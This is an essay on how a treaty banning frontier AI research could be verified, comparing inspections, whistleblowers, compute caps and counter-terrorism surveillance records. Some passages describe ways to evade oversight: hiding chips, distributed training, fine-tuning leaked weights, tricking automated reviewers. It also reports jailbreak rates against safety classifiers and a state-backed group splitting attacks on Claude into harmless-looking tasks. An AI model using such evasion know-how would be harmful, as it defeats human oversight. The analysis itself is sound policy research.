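Under the treaty, a company like OpenAI could keep selling access to its existing models but would have to stop frontier research. In *automated code review*, an AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether something looked forbidden, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would also need proof that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Scher considers automated checks the best way to monitor declared organisations because people would see private material only when the software flagged a problem.

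He also wants reviewers to read the code for any sizeable training run on a monitored cluster and look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A covert team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it could not use the algorithm on the world's largest machines without being discovered. Code review would not stop a team that also had a large hidden cluster.

*Review before publication* is harder because the reviewer has to predict what an idea might lead to. Barnett's list of innovations includes a technique in DeepSeek-V3 that comes from a 2014 paper on making graphics chips run faster, published three years before the transformer. Another, which both models use to split text into pieces, comes from research on translating rare words. Reviewers at the time would have had no reason to stop either paper, and a reviewer who wanted to be safe today would have to delay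 a lot of ordinary computer science. Scher does not have to solve this problem because he leaves open what a treaty should forbid, but inspectors would face it every day.

Auditors could be stationed at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978. But they would have to recognise a forbidden idea in a conversation or on a whiteboard. Monitoring software on work devices would capture more, and many employers already use something similar, but a researcher could switch to a private laptop. Scher therefore suggests that high-risk researchers could work in secured rooms without personal devices, like those that governments use for classified material, but this would not stop them from thinking about their work at home. The gaps in each method can be used to justify a more intrusive one, and constant observation would also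 harm careers and scientific openness.

In *interviews*, officials would ask people with the relevant skills what they had worked on since the ban. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. This oversight protects the researcher from foreign intimidation, but a scientist on a secret state project might have to admit to the work in front of the government running it.

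Polygraphs would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose 50 out of 50,000 researchers worked on secret projects, and a test correctly classified 90 percent of liars and 90 percent of honest people. It would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 5,000 innocent people. Scher says even unreliable signals could prompt further investigation, but in this example more than 99 percent of the people investigated would be innocent.

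*Search warrants* are more promising because research leaves notes, code and results behind. An international judge accepted by the host country might approve each search. In a *sting*, agents would pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers looking for unregistered chips. Stings might catch a rogue academic or a dishonest chip owner, and they would make real recruiters harder to trust. They would hardly affect a government project whose scientists get their offers from their own ministry.

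Intelligence agencies would intercept messages, track payments for chips and staff, and recruit informants. To find groups that nobody yet suspects, they would first have to decide who was likely to break the ban. Scher compares this to the search for secret weapons programmes, but thinks AI research is harder to detect. Only the chips leave much physical trace, and the research needs few of them. Agencies can also wrongly report programmes that do not exist. Before the 2004 British inquiry that Scher cites on these methods, they had reported that Iraq held banned weapons when it did not.

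Scher expects intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Whistleblowing is also among the least invasive, but it works better against large projects than small ones. If each of 200 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting their project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent.

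Money might raise those odds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory pays no fine, so treaty members would have to fund the reward themselves. They would also have to protect the whistleblower's family, to whom the draft offers asylum. Some protection may come sooner in the United States, where Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support whistleblower protections for AI staff.

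### Has restricting knowledge worked before?

Physicists began to keep nuclear research secret before any government required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and others withheld important papers from publication in 1940. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The secrecy helped because few people knew the result and because the Germans made a mistake. By contrast, when an AI ban began, companies in several countries would already know the important methods.

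The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is widely known to have obtained one. Mark and Scher count this as a possible, indirect success for secrecy, but the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium explains the limited spread at least as much. Weapons design also has few civilian customers, while thousands of firms have legitimate uses for better AI training methods.

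It is also unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. American courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Mark and Scher consider this test the largest legal obstacle to classifying AI research. A judge might find that publishing a working bomb design poses such a threat, but a paper on more efficient training would usually be several steps away from any harm.

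The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government forbid inventors to disclose, publish or use inventions they have tried to patent. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. The law works on people who apply for patents, which a covert AI project would never do. Many AI researchers also post their results online, where no patent examiner sees them first.

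Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI research, because it too consists of mathematics and code with great commercial value. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996, which hindered its development and use by private companies. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, sued because he needed a licence to publish it. A district court agreed that his software was protected speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. The controls gave the government some time but did not last. AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because a new training method still needs a great many chips to produce a frontier model, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer can use a new cipher.

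The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for inspections. Its members may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government that was hiding something. Chemical weapons also need reactors and raw materials, while the files of a research project can fit on one drive, and their owner can erase them or send them abroad in minutes.

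The draft AI treaty would weaken such inspections by requiring its Executive Council to approve them by consensus. Only then would the host country have to grant access, within 24 hours. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, although these are the two countries that most need to check on each other.

One precedent relies on incentives rather than force. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. The draft treaty cites it as a model for researchers who lose their jobs. Paying AI researchers to do other work would intrude on them far less than monitoring them, but it would not influence those who believe in what they are building.

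### What changes when AI systems do the research?

Most mechanisms aimed at people assume that people do the research. In his 2025 talk, Scher found the small number of top researchers reassuring, but noted that this helps only while humans are the main concern. By June 2026 he thought AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

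AI systems already do some research work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under the author's direction. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, predicts that AI will begin to automate AI research and that capabilities will improve much faster within a year or two. But Scher noted in June that humans were still important to the work at AI companies.

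Automation would make covert research harder to find. AI systems have no employment records for inspectors to trace, and they would replace potential whistleblowers. If a project replaced 180 of its 200 staff with software, the yearly chance of a report would fall from 87 to 18 percent on the earlier assumptions. The software is also easy to copy and hide. Barnett's 2026 paper puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and says that nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A covert project currently needs both experts and chips, and an overseer could detect it through either. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem.

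In declared data centres, however, automated research may be easier to police than human research, because a model working on a problem produces text and code that other software can check, whereas a scientist's thoughts leave no record. Many AI companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses and could add AI research to the list. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. This advantage is limited, because the software would have to scan what every user typed to find the few doing forbidden research. Those few could also disguise their requests.

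Governments could instead try to prevent such models from existing. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and requires the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would probably make new models worse at programming, which many customers pay for. Evaluators also cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove the model was safe. And the rule would come too late if capable models were already in circulation.

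### Could a pause do without policing research?

A rival proposal from October 2026 would change the chips instead of policing researchers. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere want to halt production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make *inference-only chips*, which run existing models efficiently but lack the operations that training requires, as two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The older chips would gradually go out of service. An AI system running on the new chips could still propose better algorithms, but could not test them in a large training run on those chips.

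Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such a pause could last a decade or more. They accept that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. This worries them less than it worries Scher, because they want to stop models that go well beyond today's frontier, and training one would now take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Scher and colleagues fear that far smaller projects could become dangerous as methods improve. The Mint article says that the length of the pause depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and this proposal would leave people free to work on that.

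## How long can watching hardware replace watching people?

If chipmakers stopped making training chips, researchers could still improve training methods, and each improvement would let somebody build the same model with fewer machines. Watching hardware can replace watching people only as long as a dangerous model needs more hardware than small organisations and private individuals own.

Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, starts from a worry, much like Bostrom's, that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world easily. He thinks society needs to change significantly to cope with that, and he prefers monitoring things to monitoring people. AI is still far from that point, since the world has roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, or about one four-hundredth of a chip per person. But nobody is limited to an equal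 share, and anyone with about $31,000 can buy a whole chip.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a more detailed case in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people in all areas.) He would cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and a system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. He argues that global limits would not require the "privacy-shattering surveillance" they might seem to, because so few companies design and make the chips that a handful of them could verify compliance. The chips could also do much of the enforcing, through licences and restricted connections like those RAND examined. The overseer would receive automatic usage readings but never see data or models.

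Watching hardware would probably leave ordinary people alone at first. Very few organisations could attempt a 10²⁷ FLOP run, which would take nearly 80,000 H100s a year at 40 percent of top speed. Aguirre is less convincing when he calls existing hardware security "generally proven quite secure", given how cheaply the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from server chips. He also expects hardware monitoring to become less effective over time. Faster hardware would allow smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips, to reach the cap. Better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap, or might make compute largely irrelevant.

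### How fast the requirement falls

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs

C = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed today. Take a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now. With r = 3, it will need about 4 × 10²² FLOP in five years. With r = 60, it will need about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in two.

Small clusters can also do more than the earlier examples suggested. Those examples assumed that each H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a well-run project might get about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each chip. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years instead of five, and 10²² FLOP in about a week instead of 18 days.

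At this speed, five years of progress at the slower rate would let a single H100 train the model in about 16 months. Two years at the faster rate would cut that to about a month.

The cost falls even faster because chips improve too. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs around $17 million at the rental price used earlier. If methods improve by a factor of 3 each year and computing per dollar by a factor of 1.3, training a model with the same ability would cost about $19,000 after five years.

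### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of r range from 1.1 to 300, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They vary this much partly because they measure different things.

The factor of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. It leaves out later stages of training, in which developers now teach models to reason through problems. The factor of 60 comes from Aaron Scher's analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes those stages. For each score level on a combined benchmark, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly that compute fell. The weighted average across the levels was 60, and the median was 16. He forecast a factor of about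 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 2 and 200.

Scher measured *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Followers have an advantage because they can use *distillation*, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's article gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If a ban prevented anyone from building the first dangerous model, a covert group would have no such model to copy, so the compute requirement would probably fall more slowly than Scher estimated. If a company had already built the model and was selling access to it, Scher's rate would apply.

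Benchmarks are another problem because developers can tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good at real work. A reader who commented on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the figure was too high, partly for this reason.

The data are also limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls its method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's author mentions a factor of 30,000 implied by lines drawn through a handful of models.

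Finally, the benefit of a new method may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or a factor of about 2.2 a year. This estimate is shaky because it goes five powers of ten beyond the experiments. If it is roughly right, small projects gain the least from new methods. Part of the measured progress also came from companies building bigger clusters, in which case a cap on clusters would slow it.

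| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | New methods tested at small scale, extended to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparisons between models | 10 (range 2–400) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, all training, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 |
| Epoch AI | The author's best guess for all training | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |

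If the best guess of a 10-fold gain per year is right, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models are not that different in design. Epoch AI's author suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. That would be a problem for an overseer of hardware, because a better dataset is a file that anyone can copy and use on their own chips.

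### When monitoring would reach homes

The largest cluster that an overseer could safely ignore is roughly

n = C / (s × T)

where C is the compute that a dangerous model needs, s is the useful speed of one chip and T is how long a covert group is willing to wait. The next table assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second and a patient group that would train for two years. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so it uses two starting points: the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

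| Needed today | Yearly reduction factor | 16 H100s are enough after | One H100 is enough after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 60 | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

If the starting level were 100 times higher, watching hardware could replace watching people for about four more years at the slowest rate, but only a little over one more year at the fastest. These figures are extrapolations, and memory limits could prevent a single chip from training a large model even if it were fast enough.

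University departments, hospitals and start-ups own clusters of about 16 H100s, so once that many were enough, the overseer would have to monitor thousands of small organisations. A well-paid hobbyist can afford a single H100. A good gaming card is perhaps five times slower and has less memory. Based on speed alone, one gaming card would be enough about 18 months after a single H100 was if the yearly factor is 3, and about five months after if it is 60. The overseer would then have to monitor millions of private computers, which is the mass surveillance that monitoring hardware was supposed to avoid.

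None of the leading proponents recommends going that far. Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Aguirre suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that rules might eventually have to depend on what a system can do and how risky it is, and he defends the caps as a way to gain time. But enforcing rules about capability would still require finding the systems, and he does not explain how an overseer would find one on a home computer.

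Aguirre's four main provisions do not restrict research into better methods. Barnett thinks some restrictions on this research would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. If they slowed progress tenfold, which is the cautious end of Scher's speculative estimate, the 4.6 years in the first row would become 46. Governments would then be watching tens of thousands of researchers to avoid having to watch millions of computer owners.

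### Ways around a limit on clusters

Algorithmic progress would wear down a compute limit gradually. Barnett describes other developments that could undermine it, some of them much more suddenly.

*Distributed training* spreads one training run over many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if they could work together over the internet without losing much speed. Each site would look legal on its own. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on doing this efficiently. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. The last idea would extend a rule about chips to monitoring everybody's internet connections, and Barnett thinks a skilled group might evade it anyway.

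More chips may also go unrecorded. Besides smuggling, Barnett worries that governments expecting a ban would stockpile chips in advance and refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Even an honest government would struggle to prove to its rivals that it had no hidden stock.

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can skip most of the training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, *fine-tuning* (further training that adapts a finished model) typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning would take under 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in about ten weeks. Sara Hooker, whom the paper quotes, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Aguirre and Barnett would both adjust their thresholds over time, but a lower threshold would not affect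 a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Some models would be dangerous without any further training. If a finished model could help make a biological weapon or carry out AI research, Barnett expects that even very small clusters would need monitoring, because running the model takes so few chips. A model that can do AI research would also make the compute problem worse, because it could discover more efficient training methods using inference alone. *Beyond Training* warns that an overseer could not rely for long on compute use to recognise powerful inference, because such inference will need less compute as methods improve.

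For this reason, Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of such models. He thinks governments could repair a failure of chip monitoring, but that continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. He also sees no clear warning sign before the point of no return, so he recommends acting early. This is reasonable for cheap measures such as counting chips, but the argument is weaker for intrusive ones, because without a warning sign nobody can show that they are needed yet.

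### Why large clusters still matter

Falling computing requirements have not yet enabled small groups to build frontier models. Barnett reports in 2026 that relatively few large data centres still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Companies have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to shrink their clusters.

Big clusters may also be necessary for the most important discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed earlier research and ran small tests of its own. The team found that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions, and that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. But Barnett studied 36 innovations and concluded that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

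The two studies partly answer different questions, because Barnett counted every innovation once while the Chicago team concentrated on the largest. If a few advances account for most of the progress, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, the hardware needed for those few matters more than the average across all innovations. But the transformer is one of those few, and its original experiments were small enough to run on a single modern chip. Researchers needed large clusters to learn how valuable it was, but a covert group would not have to repeat that work because its value is now widely known.

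How long hardware monitoring remains sufficient therefore depends on what a government wants. It could slow the leading companies by watching large data centres for as long as frontier models are trained in them, but to keep a particular capability away from everybody, it would have to watch smaller and smaller sites each year. Better defences could ease this task. For instance, a model that finds flaws in today's software will be less dangerous once programmers have fixed those flaws.

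Barnett suggests that governments could keep large sites important for longer by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent from cloud companies instead. Universities and start-ups would still have access to computing power, and the chips would stay in a few buildings that inspectors could visit. But a researcher who now works on a machine under their desk would have to use one whose owner checks customers' identities and records how much they compute.

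## What does counter-terrorism show about surveillance of this kind?

A cloud provider that checks every customer collects information about many harmless people to find a few dangerous ones. Intelligence agencies have done the same against terrorism since 2001, on a far larger scale, and reviewers with access to secret files have examined what it achieved. No other field has as long a record of mass surveillance justified by rare catastrophes. People also cite terrorism as a reason to monitor AI, because a capable model might help someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual make a weapon.

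### Why an accurate test can still fail

Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that a surveillance system flags 99 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everybody else. That would be far more accurate than any known method, but it would flag about 300,000 innocent people along with 2,970 plotters. This is called the *base-rate problem*. When offenders are very rare, even a tiny error rate among the innocent produces more false alarms than true ones.

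The chance that a flag is correct is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of offenders in the population, h is the share of offenders that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent people or sites that it wrongly flags. Now suppose that an overseer applies an equally accurate test to 10,000 data centres, of which ten are breaking a treaty.

| | People | Data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
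| Number watched | 300 million | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 3,000 | 10 |
| Offenders caught | 2,970 | About 10 |
| False alarms | About 300,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 1% | 50% |

The flags are more reliable for data centres only because the example assumes that violators are a hundred times more common there, which could reasonably be doubted. But even if only one data centre in 100,000 were breaking the rules, the test would raise only about ten false alarms, and inspectors could visit all of those sites within weeks. Watching a small number of objects is therefore manageable even when almost every flag is wrong.

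Spending one day checking each of 300,000 people would occupy about 1,400 investigators for a year. A large country could employ that many, but a day is rarely enough to rule out a plot. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 2,940 plotters and only 300 innocent people under suspicion if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the errors tend to coincide. For example, both tests may flag an innocent chemistry teacher with relatives in a war zone. For a data centre, the overseer can go inside and look, which is a very different kind of second test.

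The first test is also harder to build for terrorism than the example implies. Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper pointed out in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that banks can learn to recognise card fraud because they see thousands of cases every year. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to show a reliable pattern. Violations of an AI treaty would be rare too, but an overseer could stage forbidden training runs and measure what they look like, which nobody can do with terrorist plots.

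### What the American telephone records achieved

The best-documented test of mass surveillance is a programme that the National Security Agency (NSA) ran under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The agency collected nearly all the calling records of certain American telephone companies every day and kept them for five years. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

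NSA analysts started each search from a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had linked to terrorism on reasonable suspicion, rather than testing the whole population. They could then retrieve the records of everyone that number had contacted, of those people's contacts, and of the contacts' contacts. If each person had called 100 others and none of the lists overlapped, one starting number would lead to about a million people.

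Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five members from both parties, then reviewed it. The members received classified briefings and documents, and sent the intelligence agencies draft passages about the programme's effectiveness so that officials could correct factual errors. David Medine, the board's chairman, told Congress that nobody outside the board had reviewed the substance of its conclusions (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).

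The agencies listed 54 counter-terrorism successes to which their surveillance had contributed, 12 of which involved the telephone records. PCLOB (2014) examined those 12 to determine what the records had added in each case and whether a narrower request to a telephone company would have produced the same result.

| What the records did | Cases out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
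| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the collection had been illegal. The judges added that the classified file did not support any suggestion in officials' public statements that the records had played a larger role in his case.

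Officials also cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA found him by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whom it was already monitoring. More than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office then worked on the case, and Zazi abandoned the plan when he learned that they were following him. The telephone records contributed one new number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

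The agencies argued that the database let them work faster, search further back and see indirect contacts. PCLOB accepted that it could do these things but found no case in which they had produced a result that investigators could not have obtained otherwise. Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who telephoned an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. But the NSA already knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for only the calls to that number. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI.

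Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. A defender could compare the programme to insurance, which may be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Statistics give this argument some support. If a programme stops no plots in seven years, its true average could still be as high as 0.43 a year (3 ÷ 7, the usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence), or one plot every two to three years. A short record therefore cannot prove that surveillance is useless against rare events. The stronger evidence against the programme is that, even in the agencies' own best cases, having everybody's records gave almost no benefit over having only the suspects' records.

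In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion without secret files. They tried to establish what had started the investigation of each of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism, or who had died or been named in similar cases, since 2001. The telephone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and Section 702, the law on foreigners' communications, in 4.4 percent. Tips, informants and ordinary police work started most of the others. But they could not identify the starting point in more than a quarter of cases, and agencies have reason to keep their most valuable methods out of court. The researchers also found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before it began wiretapping Moalin, so a faster database would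 hardly have helped.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under its replacement, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. This was less intrusive, but it did not make the records much more useful. The board reviewed the new system in 2020 and found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

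### Section 702 and the case for targeted collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a better record. It lets American agencies obtain emails, calls and other messages from communications companies without an individual warrant if the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 such targets in 2025. The oversight board does not consider this bulk collection because the agencies choose each target separately, but they also collect the messages of Americans who write to the targets.

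PCLOB's staff concluded in their *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that the United States is safer with the programme than without it. They used classified briefings and correspondence with the agencies to study how the programme had changed since 2023. In one of their examples, American intelligence helped foreign police prevent a planned attack on a well-known concert in Europe. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information that the NSA obtained under Section 702.

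The briefing figure measures how often officials use the information, not what would have happened without it. The published examples are more relevant, but the intelligence agencies selected and supplied most of them. Few include enough detail for an outsider to judge whether another method would have worked. The reviewers were also less independent than in 2014, because President Trump had pressed the board's three Democrats to leave and only one member, a Republican, remained. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the document was "not a real PCLOB report". The board replied that its staff had followed rules adopted by the full board in 2024.

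The evidence is weakest for searches of Americans' messages within the collected data. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, quotes the full board's 2023 finding that the FBI had "struggled" to show the unique value of these searches in criminal investigations. In 2026, PCLOB's staff gave an example of such searches helping the FBI to stop an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites to attack. The number of searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress tightened the rules. The staff warned that investigators who search too rarely could miss threats.

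A British review offers stronger support for collecting data in bulk. For the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the lawyer David Anderson and a security-cleared team studied about 60 cases from the intelligence agencies and asked whether less intrusive methods would have worked. He found a proven operational case for three of the four bulk powers, including the interception of foreign communications, and a good case in principle for the fourth. The findings may differ from those on the American telephone programme partly because the FBI could order an American company to hand over a suspect's records, whereas British agencies often had no other way to reach a suspect overseas.

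The same distinction applies to AI. A government can compel a data centre on its own soil to open its records, so it gains little by collecting everybody's data in advance. It cannot compel a secret project abroad, where broad collection might reveal something that a targeted request could not.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The surveillance continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of collection on 17 March, and existing law lets an approval run its full term. Companies therefore still have to hand over data until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially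 reduced collection, though he worried that companies might start to refuse (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Reform groups fear that using the defence bill would prevent a separate vote on that question. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) thinks the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if Congress waited. President Trump has said he will oppose renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill.

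Legislators are deciding this although the public has not seen the court's latest opinion. IBTimes UK cites press reports that the judges objected to search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. Two Democratic senators say the government should have released the opinion, or a summary, by 13 September.

### How AI developers watch their users

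AI companies already run a form of mass surveillance. Software checks what users type into the leading chatbots for signs that they want help with a weapon or an attack, whether or not there was any prior reason to suspect them. Anthropic and OpenAI use broadly similar methods. *Classifiers* (programs that sort messages into categories) do most of the screening, and people examine a small share of the conversations.

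A classifier can stop a forbidden answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers to do this using artificial examples of forbidden and permitted questions, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues made the checks take much less computation by running a quick test on every exchange and a more careful one only when the first raises suspicion. Their system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

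At that rate, a service that handled a billion exchanges a day would refuse 500,000 of them, nearly all from harmless users. That error rate is tolerable because a student who is wrongly refused loses a minute and can rephrase the question. It would be unacceptable if each refusal led to a call to the police. The base-rate problem therefore matters much more for reporting users than for blocking answers.

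OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its systems send conversations about harming others to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. Anthropic also bans accounts, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven, so its investigators can look for patterns over time.

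Those patterns can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single message. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers claimed to be testing security and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic's investigators noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts as they found them, and informed the victims and the authorities. The monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after a few of the attacks had succeeded.

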